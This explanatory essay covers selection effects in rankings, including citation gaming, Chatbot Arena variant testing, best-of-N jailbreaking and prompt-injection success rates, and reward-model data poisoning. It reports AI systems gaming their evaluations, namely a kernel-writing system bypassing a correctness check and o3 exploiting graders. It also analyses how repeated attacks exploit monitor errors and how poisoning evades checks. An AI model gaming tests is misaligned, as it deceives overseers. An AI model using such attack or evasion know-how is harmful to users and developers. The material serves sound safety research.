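A university that checks only the students it admits can't compare them with those it rejects. Citation rankings allow a fairer test, because publishers retract papers by both obscure and famous authors, and public databases record these retractions. These rankings score researchers by how often other papers cite their work. Researchers can raise their scores without doing better research by citing themselves, joining a group whose members cite each other, or putting their names on papers that others wrote.

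Clarivate, which runs the Web of Science citation database, publishes an annual list of Highly Cited Researchers. About one researcher in 1,000 makes the list, according to Clarivate's *Evaluation and selection* (2025). In 2022, Gali Halevi, who directed Clarivate's Institute for Scientific Information, told the news site Retraction Watch that a place on the list often brings promotion, job offers and bonuses. Universities benefit too, because the list feeds into a well-known world ranking. The rewards therefore depend on passing a threshold, but it is so high that even researchers who barely pass it are near the top.

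### How Clarivate screens its list

Clarivate starts its Highly Cited Researchers list with the 1% of papers most cited in their field and year, over an 11-year window, according to Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers in Highly Cited Researchers* (2025). It excludes retracted papers and those with more than 30 authors, and an algorithm then makes a longlist of people who wrote enough of the remaining papers.

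Clarivate then screens the longlist for warning signs. Clarivate's *The continuing evolution of the Highly Cited Researchers list* lists the main ones as excessive self-citation, rings of researchers who repeatedly cite one another, implausibly high output, and a record of misconduct such as fabricated data or fake peer review. According to Halevi, analysts object, for example, to publishing two or three papers a week over long periods and to getting more than half of one's citations from co-authors. Clarivate keeps the exact thresholds secret because publishing them might encourage gaming.

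The screen now removes about a quarter of the longlist.

| List | People excluded | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 300 | 4.5% |
| 2022 | about 550 | about 7% |
| 2023 | over 1,000 | about 13% |
| 2024 | 2,045 | 23% |
| 2025 | about 2,400 | about 26% |

Clarivate published the shares for 2021 and 2024. The other shares are the number excluded divided by the number excluded plus the number named. Halevi gave the 2022 count, which Clarivate later rounded down to 500. The 2023 count is from Clarivate's *Highly Cited Researchers 2023* (2023), and the 2025 count is from Times Higher Education's *‘Hyperprolific authors’ omitted from highly cited researcher list* (2025). The newest list names 6,802 people, but Clarivate's *Highly Cited Researchers* (2026) does not give the number excluded.

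In 2022, Halevi worried that gaming or misconduct might affect up to 10% of candidates within a few years. Exclusions passed 10% the next year, but Clarivate was also expanding its checks. In 2022 it began to search for misconduct in all of a candidate's papers, including rarely cited ones, and in 2023 it added tips from universities and whistleblowers. Before 2025, analysts applied some criteria by hand, and only to particular regions or disciplines. An algorithm now applies them to all candidates.

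Stricter screening could explain the whole rise. If a quarter of the longlist had been gaming citations all along, a screen that caught 18% of them in 2021 and 92% in 2024 would produce the published exclusion rates for those years. Clarivate believes that gaming has increased, and points to businesses that sell fake papers and to online markets for authorship. That's plausible, but we can't tell from the number of exclusions how much of the rise comes from more gaming and how much from better detection.

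Exclusion also doesn't establish misconduct. Clarivate's *Celebrating excellence, elevating integrity standards* (2025) notes that it may just mean a researcher's citations come from too narrow a group. In 2025, Clarivate turned down 432 potential awards because of extreme output, most of them in China. Clarivate says that in mainland China and some other Asian countries, authorship is often based on seniority rather than active participation. A department head who accepts authorship by custom may be taking undeserved credit without trying to raise a citation count. Because the screen can exclude people who aren't manipulating citations and miss careful manipulators, the true share could be above or below 23%.

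A more basic problem with using the figures to test the share claim is that Clarivate screens nobody below the longlist. The same checks would probably flag far fewer ordinary researchers, since few people publish three papers a week. But high output also helps researchers get onto the longlist, so flags for it would become more common as citations rise even if everyone had honestly written every paper.

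### The two years without mathematics

Clarivate dropped mathematics from the list in 2023. David Pendlebury, its head of research analysis, told Retraction Watch that one topic had come to dominate the category, which had "all the markings of people gaming".

Mathematicians publish and cite relatively little, and they divide into many small specialities, so a modest citation ring can have a large effect. Suppose 1% of researchers belong to a ring that gives each member 40 extra citations. If honest counts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, Bayes' rule implies that ring members make up 36% of the researchers at three standard deviations above the honest average. If the standard deviation is 200, they make up only 1.8% at the equivalent score. Real citation counts are more skewed than a bell curve, so the exact shares would differ, but the same boost has a much larger effect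 where honest scores are close together.

Mathematics returned to Clarivate's list of highly cited researchers in 2025, with 65 names. Clarivate now screens the field's highly cited papers before it works out who qualifies. It also asked Domingo Docampo, a mathematician at the University of Vigo, to run its nominees through his own algorithm, which weights citations by the quality of the papers they come from. The two methods agreed, which is reassuring about the 65, but we can't tell from this how many people on the earlier lists got in through manipulation.

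In every field, Clarivate also removed highly cited papers by people it had excluded in 2024 over integrity concerns. The share of researchers who kept their place from one year to the next fell from about 70% to 60%. Some of that fall is due to the stricter screen, but Clarivate says the change also made room for researchers whom the removed papers had overshadowed.

### Retractions among famous and ordinary authors

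Retraction data allow a comparison between highly cited scientists and other authors, which Clarivate's exclusions do not. In *Retraction Prevalence and Gender Imbalance Among Highly Cited Authors and All Authors*, Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues linked 39,468 retractions to authors in Scopus, Elsevier's citation database. Of 217,097 highly cited scientists, 3.3% had at least one retraction, compared with 0.7% of other authors with at least five publications.

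"Highly cited" here means roughly the top 2% of a subfield. The ranking uses a composite score that accounts for co-authorship and for whether someone was the sole, first or last author. Ioannidis (2026), in *August 2026 data-update for "Updated science-wide author databases of standardized citation indicators"*, says the score focuses on citations rather than the number of publications.

Highly cited scientists are nearly five times as likely as others to have a retraction, which is consistent with the share claim. But the bulk claim is far off, because about nine in ten authors with a retraction are not highly cited. Of the roughly 10.4 million authors in the study, 7,083 highly cited authors have a retraction, compared with roughly 71,000 others.

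The gap might come from publishing more papers rather than from a greater tendency to cheat. Each extra paper is another chance of a retraction, just as each extra draw in best-of-n is another chance of a manipulated answer. If every paper carries the same risk, the group at 3.3% would only need to have written about 4.8 times as many papers per person as the group at 0.7%, such as 24 papers compared with five. Since the comparison group includes everyone with at least five publications, a gap of that size in average output is quite plausible.

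Greater scrutiny could also explain part of the difference. More people read a highly cited author's papers, and some of them look for mistakes. If a problem in those papers is twice as likely to be caught, then publishing 2.4 times as many papers as other authors would explain the whole difference.

A retraction doesn't prove manipulation either. Ioannidis and colleagues excluded retractions that were clearly not the author's fault and those where the journal had republished the paper, but retractions for authors' honest mistakes remain in the data. Citation trading can also go on for years without a retraction, so retractions only indirectly measure the kind of manipulation that raises this score.

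Some details are harder to explain by output alone. *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* (2025), an earlier analysis of the same highly cited scientists, found that those with retractions had published more than those without, but also cited themselves more and had started publishing more recently. Among highly cited men who began publishing after 2011, 8.7% had a retraction, compared with 4.2% of those who began between 2002 and 2011. The figures for women were 4.9% and 3.0%. The newer authors have had less time to write papers, and other people have had less time to find faults in those papers.

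However, newcomers who reach the top 2% that quickly are unusual. Some are brilliant, some publish extraordinarily fast and some cheat, and the retraction rate doesn't distinguish between them. Differences between countries are also hard to interpret. In Pakistan, 27.8% of highly cited scientists had a retraction, which may reflect stronger incentives to game the system, closer scrutiny by outsiders, or both.

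The evidence supports a modest version of the share claim, that a highly cited author is more likely than an ordinary one to have had a paper retracted. This doesn't mean that any given paper by a highly cited author is less trustworthy. Highly cited authors could even have fewer retractions per paper.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare authors with similar output at different citation levels and apply the same checks to all of them.

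### Testing 27 models and publishing one

AI developers can decide how many times to attempt a leaderboard and which attempt the public sees. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by the company LMArena, users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into ratings similar to those used in chess.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large developers privately tested many variants of a model on the arena before release and could choose which result to make public. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models.

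Even if all 27 variants are equally good, their measured ratings will differ by chance. The highest of 27 draws from a bell curve is on average two standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant will beat the average by about twice the measurement noise. On the arena's scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. With N votes against evenly matched opponents, and ignoring ties, the standard error of a rating is roughly

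347 / √N

With 1,200 votes that is 10 points, so a developer who publishes the best of 27 identical variants gains about 20 points from luck.

A gain of 20 points can decide first place when the leaders are close. Suppose ten developers have equally good models, and nine test one variant each while the tenth tests 27. If ratings from the test period decide the ranking, the tenth developer has a 75% chance of coming first, because it tested 27 of the 36 variants and each is equally likely to win.

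LMArena replied that any developer could test models before release, and that if one developer tested more often than another, this did not mean the other was treated unfairly. It also said it had designed its rules to prevent developers from simply reporting their highest test score, because it publishes a rating only for the model a developer releases.

This is a good answer to the problem of luck if the arena collects new votes after the release. Discarding the 1,200 test votes removes the expected inflation, while keeping them and adding 10,800 new ones shrinks it from 20 points to two.

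New votes don't remove the advantage when voters really like some variants more than others. If the variants' true appeal varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as the noise, the highest-scoring of 27 will test about 28 points above average, and about 14 of those points will remain however many new votes come in. Choosing that variant is ordinary product testing if voters prefer it because it is more accurate. But if they prefer it because it is chattier or more flattering, the developer has raised the score without improving what most people think it measures.

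Llama 4 also showed how a developer could get around the rule about released models. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which reached second place. When LMArena later tested the version the public could download, it came 32nd. LMArena said Meta had not interpreted its policy as it expected developers to, and changed the rules.

That is a clear case of an inflated score at the top, but it's less clear that selective submission explains the top of the leaderboard in general. Companies with the resources to test dozens of variants often have the best models, so private testing would be common among the leaders even if it didn't raise their scores.

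### Training for what the test measures

A developer can also raise a score by improving only the abilities that a benchmark covers. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks that leaves out some of what users need, the developer has no incentive to work on the omitted abilities, even if no test question leaks.

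Truong and colleagues suggest keeping the tasks private and drawing them at random. A developer who doesn't know which tasks will come up has to prepare for all those that might. If the developer's guesses about the tasks match what society needs, the best strategy for the developer is also the best for society.

The protection wears off with use. Scoring models on a single task gives very noisy results. Averaging over k tasks cuts the variance by a factor of about k, but it also tells developers more about what the evaluator tests. If there are N possible tasks and developers see which ones the evaluator used, the upper limit on the harm from specialising after t rounds grows in proportion to

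kt / (kt + N)

With 1,000 possible tasks and one task per round, this fraction is about 5% after 50 rounds. With 20 tasks per round, it is 50%. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators keep adding new kinds of tasks instead of reusing the same collection. Their model leaves out a drawback of the noisy alternative, which is that a developer gains more from submitting 27 variants when the test is noisier.

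Clarivate's secret thresholds work on a similar principle and may become less effective in a similar way, because anyone can see each year who made the list.

Specialising need not make the leaders more suspect than anyone else, because every developer may be training for the same public tasks.

### High scores that came from breaking the test

Other leading results came from defeating the test, like the ReLU program that returned its input unchanged. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote GPU kernels and reported speedups of 10 to 100 times. Outside users soon found that a kernel with one of the most impressive results was slower than the standard software. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. People noticed this kernel because its result was spectacular,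 so it shows that such results can be false but not how often they are.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model exploited the grader in about 30% of its attempts at RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The rate was only 0.7% on a larger collection of mostly software tasks. METR thought the most likely reason for the difference was that the model could see the scoring code in RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every attempt, so cheating was no more common among the high-scoring attempts than among the low-scoring ones.

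The audits by Zhang and colleagues and by Bhandari and colleagues, which covered every successful result, found that fewer than 1% were hacks.

But manipulation can be rare among all the winners and still common among the very best. Zhang and colleagues found four hacks among 453 kernels. If all four had been among the ten fastest, the rate in the top ten would have been 40%.

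## What do repeated jailbreak attempts show about rare outputs?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give a harmful answer its developers trained it to refuse. A model's answers are partly random, so an attacker can make the same request many times and keep the first harmful answer. This is best-of-n with only two scores, harmful and not harmful. The attacker picks the winner and wants a harmful one, whereas the person who picks the top score in an exam or an auction wants an honest one. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a thousand tries, someone who asks once is unlikely to get it, but someone who asks 10,000 times should get it about ten times.

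Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured how much the extra attempts help. They tried each of 159 harmful requests up to 10,000 times in randomly varied forms. Their attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which at least one attempt obtained a harmful answer. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, one plain attempt per request succeeded on only one request, an ASR of 0.6%. The ASR rose to 41% with 100 varied attempts per request and 78% with 10,000.

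Much of the success came from varying the requests. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 varied attempts succeeded on 24% of requests, about 3.5 times as many as 500 repeats of the plain request.

With N attempts per request, the results roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

A curve of this form through the two Sonnet figures for varied attempts has b ≈ 0.28 and predicts an 88% success rate at 100,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues tested such forecasts by fitting the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the final success rate, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break.

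When Hughes and colleagues sent the successful prompts again, they got a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. The rate was 30% for text prompts alone, and 46% for text prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If every attempt at a request had the same 1% chance of success, a successful prompt would work again 1% of the time. If 1% of prompts always worked and the rest never did, it would work again every time. The results fall between these two cases, so the successful prompts were better than average, but their first success was also partly due to chance.

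This is regression to the mean again, as when the top exam candidate tends to score lower on a second paper. The drop matters less to an attacker who needs only one harmful answer than to an examiner who wants a candidate who will do well again.

### Repeated attempts on newer models

Those models are now old, and newer ones resist jailbreaks better. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, on 7,826 harmful requests, and other models re-checked every apparent success. Most attacks failed. Nearly all the confirmed successes came from attacks that adapted to earlier refusals, usually within one or two revisions, so further revisions added little.

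Several system cards, the documents developers publish with new models, include the developer's own test results for repeated prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. VentureBeat reported the figures from the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same kind of attack never succeeded in 200 attempts.

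Later models did better. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a separate browser test with 129 scenarios, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an outside prompt-injection benchmark. Anthropic also found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. But Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did.

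How much a result of zero shows depends on the number of tests. If 2.3% of all browser scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would still contain no vulnerable ones about 5% of the time.

The share of attacks that succeed can also differ greatly from the share of environments where at least one attack succeeds. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each of a set of browser environments and reported that 1.4% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded with improved safeguards. If each attack had an independent 1.4% chance of success, the attacker would succeed at least once in about 76% of environments. If all the successes came from a few very weak environments, that share could be as low as 1.4%.

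### Why extra attempts bring less and less

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's success rates for Opus 4.5 at three numbers of attempts. The last column below shows 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the success rate for a single attempt and N is the number of attempts.

| Attempts | Reported success rate | Rate if every target were equally hard |
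|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula predicts the results fairly well for ten attempts but badly for a hundred, probably because the chance of success varies between targets, as it did between tasks with and without a loophole.

Differences in difficulty between requests can also produce the power law. For one request with success chance p per attempt, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small, so it falls exponentially with N. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts, F(N), is the average of (1 − p)^N over all requests. N attempts break nearly every request with p far above 1/N and almost none with p far below it, so F(N) is roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N. At large N, the curve therefore depends entirely on how many requests have a success chance close to zero.

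Suppose half the requests have a success chance of 10% per attempt, a quarter have 1%, an eighth have 0.1%, and so on. The share of requests still unbroken is 65% after 10 attempts, 33% after 100, 16% after 1,000, and 8% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves this share, which is a power law with b = 0.30. If every request instead had the average success chance of 5.3%, only about 0.5% would be unbroken after 100 attempts.

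Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved the general result. If the density of p near zero behaves like C·p^(b − 1), then for large N

F(N) ≈ C Γ(b) N^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which gives a constant for any fixed b. When F is small, −log(ASR) is almost equal to F, so this is the same curve that Hughes and colleagues fitted, with a = CΓ(b). Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the average implies a power law in the density of p near zero.

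The theory explains an exception in the original data, where success against Llama 3 8B, a small open model, rose faster than a power law. Hughes and colleagues had jailbroken that model on every request within their budget of attempts, so it had no cluster of requests with a near-zero chance of success. Evidence also suggests that difficulty depends largely on the request. When Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many attempts each one took, the rankings for most pairs of models correlated at 0.6 to 0.8.

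Requests with a success chance near zero are also the hardest to measure. If 100 attempts at a request all fail, its success chance might be 0.5% or zero. A tester who records it as zero will predict that the request never succeeds, and will underestimate what a persistent attacker can do.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by assuming that the success chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. A Beta distribution follows a power law near zero, with an exponent set by a parameter α (alpha). Once a tester has estimated α from n attempts per request, the forecast for N attempts is

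F(N) ≈ F(n) × (n/N)^α

If a third of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about a sixth will be unbroken after 1,000. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, across three attack methods, two models and two graders. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the method that treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate.

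They also found that an attack that does better with one attempt may do worse with many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method started behind another but overtook it by the 15th attempt. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other method. A method can do well on the first try by succeeding reliably on easy requests, while making almost no progress on hard ones.

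### The dispute over the hardest requests

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that there is no fixed power law. Biroli attacked five small open models with up to 400 harmful requests and up to 10,000 attempts per request, and measured the exponent b separately at different numbers of attempts. For one model, b rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at a few hundred, with no sign of levelling off. Making ten times as many attempts removes about a fifth of the remaining failures when b is 0.1 and 99% when b is 2.

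Biroli explains this by proposing that the success chances follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of p follows a bell curve. Extremely hard requests are then rarer than under any power law. In the example above, each tenfold increase in attempts halved the failures. Under a log-normal, the first increase might halve them, the second might leave a quarter of those remaining, and the third might leave an eighth of the rest.

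The two accounts can give very different forecasts. Suppose a third of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts. If each further tenfold increase in attempts halves that share, as the power law predicts, about 8% will be unbroken after 10,000 attempts. If the first increase instead divides the share by four and the second divides it by eight, only about 1% will be. A developer who wrongly relies on the power law will think the model is safer than it is.

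Biroli fitted a log-normal and a Beta distribution to results from up to 100 attempts on two models, then predicted the share of requests that would remain unbroken after up to 10,000 attempts. The log-normal predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta predictions by about 1.7 for one model and nearly 2 for the other. The results from Hughes and colleagues also lean toward the log-normal, because their forecasts were too low for the models that broke most often and the GPT-4o results bent slightly away from the fitted line.

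This is good evidence against a fixed exponent in small models, but it is less clear whether it applies to the largest ones. Biroli set the strength of the random changes so that typically 1–5% of attempts succeeded, and a well-defended model may have many more requests with success rates near zero. The two distributions also agree over short ranges. On one of Biroli's models they were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, so Feng and colleagues' forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000 could work well even if the Beta assumption is wrong for larger numbers of attempts.

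Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, describe a third pattern. In their formula, the failure rate after k attempts is proportional to

k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ (mu) is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest request carries some risk, μ is positive and the share of requests not yet jailbroken eventually falls exponentially. For instance, if every attempt has at least a 0.1% chance of success, at most about one request in 22,000 will still not be jailbroken after 10,000 attempts. Halder and colleagues found that a strong attack shifted a small Llama model to the exponential pattern, while a stronger commercial model stayed close to a power law.

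Biroli thinks the exponential pattern may come from the size of the test set. Any finite list of requests has a hardest one. Once repeated attempts have broken almost all the others, that request accounts for most of the average failure rate, and its own failure rate falls exponentially. When Biroli used random subsets of the requests, the exponential pattern began later for larger subsets, as this explanation predicts. This supports the explanation for Biroli's models but doesn't rule out a real change when a strong attack removes the safest cases. Telling the two apart would take much larger sets of requests.

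All three accounts assume that each attempt at a request has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. That assumption fails for attacks that adapt to refusals. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, which covers several such attacks, instead fits a curve that rises quickly and then levels off as the attacker uses more computing power.

### Grading errors that look like successes

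An attacker who retries until a grading program marks an answer as harmful may end up with a harmless answer that the program marked by mistake. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if a grading program wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and the errors are independent, it will report a success on about 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts each, even if the model never gives a harmful answer.

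Nguyen and colleagues then sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model, 100 times without changing the wording. The success rate depended heavily on the grader.

| Way of judging the 100 answers | Requests counted as successes |
|---|---|
| No stock refusal phrase in the answer | 100% |
| A trained classifier | 80% |
| A language model with stricter written criteria | 50% |
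| Informal reading by one of the researchers | about 42% |

The first method counts an answer as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. Some of the answers it accepted were incoherent text that included words from the request. But the stricter figures are still far above zero, the rate on all three automated measures when the model answered each request once. Repetition alone therefore seems to have obtained harmful answers to perhaps 40–50% of the requests. The informal reading is weak evidence because it rests on one person's judgement, but it agreed closely with the strict grader on the cases that grader had counted as successes.

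The choice of grader can also reverse a comparison between attacks. In the same study, one of eight attack methods ranked first under the refusal-phrase check, with a 96% success rate, and last under the strict criteria, with 2.7%. Nguyen and colleagues looked at 50 of the answers it produced from one model and found that 31 only restated the request. No grader was always the more lenient one. Another method had a 0% success rate under the classifier and 37% under the strict grader.

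In Biroli's data, automated graders made large errors on individual answers. Two graders read the same answers, and one flagged 4.4% of them while the other flagged 0.3%. In a check of 500 answers, a person who didn't know the graders' verdicts agreed with 14% of the first grader's flags and 79% of the second's. The first grader still found more harmful answers, about 0.6% of all answers compared with 0.2%, because it flagged so many more. The person also judged some of the unflagged answers harmful, which suggests that roughly 3% of the answers neither grader flagged were harmful, with a plausible range of 1% to 9%. Even at 1%, the graders would have missed more harmful answers than they caught.

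Grading errors can also change the shape of the curve. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, every request will appear to succeed at least 1% of the time, so after 1,000 attempts practically every request will look broken. That would produce the exponential pattern even if half the requests were unbreakable. Biroli's results are consistent with this. Under the looser grader, the hardest request for one model appeared to succeed about 1 time in 100, while under stricter grading as many as 43 of the 400 requests never broke in 10,000 attempts.

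Hughes and colleagues reduced this problem by reading every answer their grader flagged. That makes their 78% much more trustworthy than an automated count, although they also counted answers that gave only part of the harmful information. A false alarm could still end the attempts on a request too early, and if a person later rejected the answer, the request counted as unbroken. These early stops cause some of the levelling-off in their curves.

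### What the defender sees

Harmful answers appear in the tail of a model's outputs in these studies because the attacker searches for them there. They rank at the top only on the attacker's measure. If a developer scored the same answers for helpfulness, or for how suspicious they look to a monitoring program, a harmful answer could land anywhere on either scale. If the monitor blocks the most suspicious answers, the harmful ones that reach the attacker are those it rated too low. Repeated attempts then select for the monitor's errors as well as the model's, so a developer who reviews only the answers with the highest suspicion scores will miss the harmful ones that got through.

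Most of the manipulation fails, and the failures are often easier to spot than the success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker will fail 99 times on average before succeeding. A developer who suspends any account after 20 refusals of the same harmful request would stop this attacker before the first success 82% of the time. If the chance is 10% per attempt, the rule works only 12% of the time, so it protects best against the rarest outputs.

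Repeated jailbreak attempts can be easy to notice. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public experiment that invited strangers to email an AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, including one person who sent 20 variations in four minutes, but the file never leaked. The volume of email and the assistant's rapid requests to the mail service triggered Google's fraud detection, and Google suspended the account. After about 500 emails, the assistant noted that the volume looked like a coordinated security exercise.

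The assistant ran on Opus 4.6, the same model that attackers broke in most of the graphical-interface tests, so the setting matters a great deal. Irarrázaval had told it not to reply to emails, which made a leak less likely and gave the attackers no feedback. The attempts were also not independent at first, because the assistant read emails in batches and a few obvious attacks made it more suspicious of the rest. Irarrázaval then changed the setup so that it read each email without seeing the others.

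Developers can't see the trail of attempts if the attacker runs an open model on a private computer. The trail is also shorter once somebody has found a prompt that works. In Hughes and colleagues' retests, text prompts succeeded 30% of the time on average. At that rate, someone who copies a prompt has a 66% chance of getting a harmful answer within three tries.

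## Can poisoned training data take over the answers a model ranks highest?

Someone who repeats a jailbreak has to find the rare harmful answer themselves. But when a developer uses a reward model to pick the best of many answers, an attacker who can change what the reward model scores highly can have the developer's system find that answer for them. One way to change the scores is data poisoning, which means planting training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants.

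A reward model learns from preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, each with a label for the one people preferred. It gives every answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores until this formula fits the labels as closely as possible:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If a reward model scores answer A two points above answer B, it predicts an 88% chance that people prefer A. The labels it learns from don't record why an answer was preferred. If the preferred answers in enough pairs praise a soft drink, the reward model can learn to give extra points for praising it.

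Developers can use the trained reward model to pick the best of n answers whenever someone asks a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that this method needs no extra training and works with almost any language model. Developers can also use the reward model to train the language model to write such answers on the first attempt, either by reinforcement learning or by fine-tuning on best-of-n winners.

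### How hard best-of-n selects

Imagine ranking every answer a model might give to a prompt by its score, and let u be the share that score below a particular answer. Best-of-n makes that answer n·u^(n−1) times as likely as it is in a single draw. With 64 draws, the very best-scoring answers become 64 times as likely, and an answer in the middle practically never wins. The KL divergence from the original model is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners, which comes to

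log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 0.19 for two answers, 3.2 for 64, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. (It is an upper bound, because the true divergence is smaller if the model sometimes repeats an answer word for word.)

The formula doesn't depend on the reward model, so the bound is the same whether a clean reward model or a poisoned one picks from 64 answers. The bound measures how strongly the developer is selecting, but not which qualities the selection favors.

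### What happens to true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as selection gets harder. Human labels were too expensive, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true judge and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then picked answers with a small model and scored the winners with the large one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, true quality R rose and then fell along the curve

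R = d(α − βd)

where R is measured from its starting level and α and β depend on the reward model. They chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000.

The formula implies that quality returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of the peak. If quality peaks at 20 answers, the benefit is gone by about 9,700 answers. Larger reward models and more preference data gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), researchers have since found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a reward model.

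More recent reward models often hold up better at moderate n. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers was better than average. The six exceptions were six models on the same set of programming problems. For three of those models, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs did 8 to 17 percentage points worse than picking one at random. One of the three was a 7B Starling model. Kwa and colleagues had found light-tailed errors in a Starling model of that size, so light tails in one kind of text don't guarantee safe selection in another.

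Gui and colleagues also prove that a flaw confined to the top one in 1,000 scores can change a best-of-32 result by at most about 3 percentage points, but a best-of-1,000 result by up to 63. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* used 10,000 answers per problem and six highly ranked reward models. Wrong answers scored lower on average, but their scores often varied more, as in the earlier example with two bell curves. In some tests, accuracy did fall as n grew.

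*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) analyses another problem, which occurs with hard prompts. If only one answer in 1,000 is acceptable, a set of 64 contains an acceptable one just 6% of the time. The reward model still selects an answer from every set, and it may give a bad one a passing score.

The simplest remedy is to stop sampling earlier. Gui and colleagues used half of their prompts to choose a limit on n and the other half to test it. The limit raised accuracy by 9 percentage points in the six bad combinations and by a little under one point overall. This method requires known correct answers. *Tail Competition* instead fits two bell curves to the scores and stops when the lower-scoring group seems likely to overtake the higher one. With the reward model that failed most often, this second method improved accuracy where plain best-of-n was getting worse, and it used fewer answers.

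Stopping early usually sacrifices little quality. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which argues for a more pessimistic way of selecting answers, shows that if quality follows a bell curve, even a perfect judge choosing among n answers gains only in proportion to the square root of log n. Going from 64 answers to 6,400 raises the expected quality of the best answer from about 2.3 standard deviations above average to 3.7.

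### How 1% becomes 47%

A poisoner deliberately adds an error to the reward model, whereas over-optimisation exploits errors that nobody planted. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a feature the poisoner chose, such as praise for a brand, and the poisoned reward model always ranks those answers first. By the earlier formula for repeated draws, best-of-n then returns an answer with that feature 4% of the time with four answers, 47% with 64 and 92% with 256.

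Developers usually check a reward model by testing how often it agrees with people about pairs of answers. This test could easily miss the problem, because only about 2% of random pairs would contain a planted answer, and a clean test set would contain none.

Training on the winners compounds the effect. If the model learns to produce the feature exactly as often as the winners contained it, three rounds of best-of-4 would raise the rate from 1% to 4%, then 15%, then 47%, the same final rate as a single selection from 64 answers. Three rounds of best-of-32 would match a single selection from 32,768.

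Real reward models don't always rank answers with the planted feature first, and beating one rival is much easier than beating 31. If all scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a planted answer that beats a random rival 95% of the time ranks first among 32 answers about 60% of the time. One that beats a random rival 80% of the time ranks first only 22% of the time.

### Best-of-Venom

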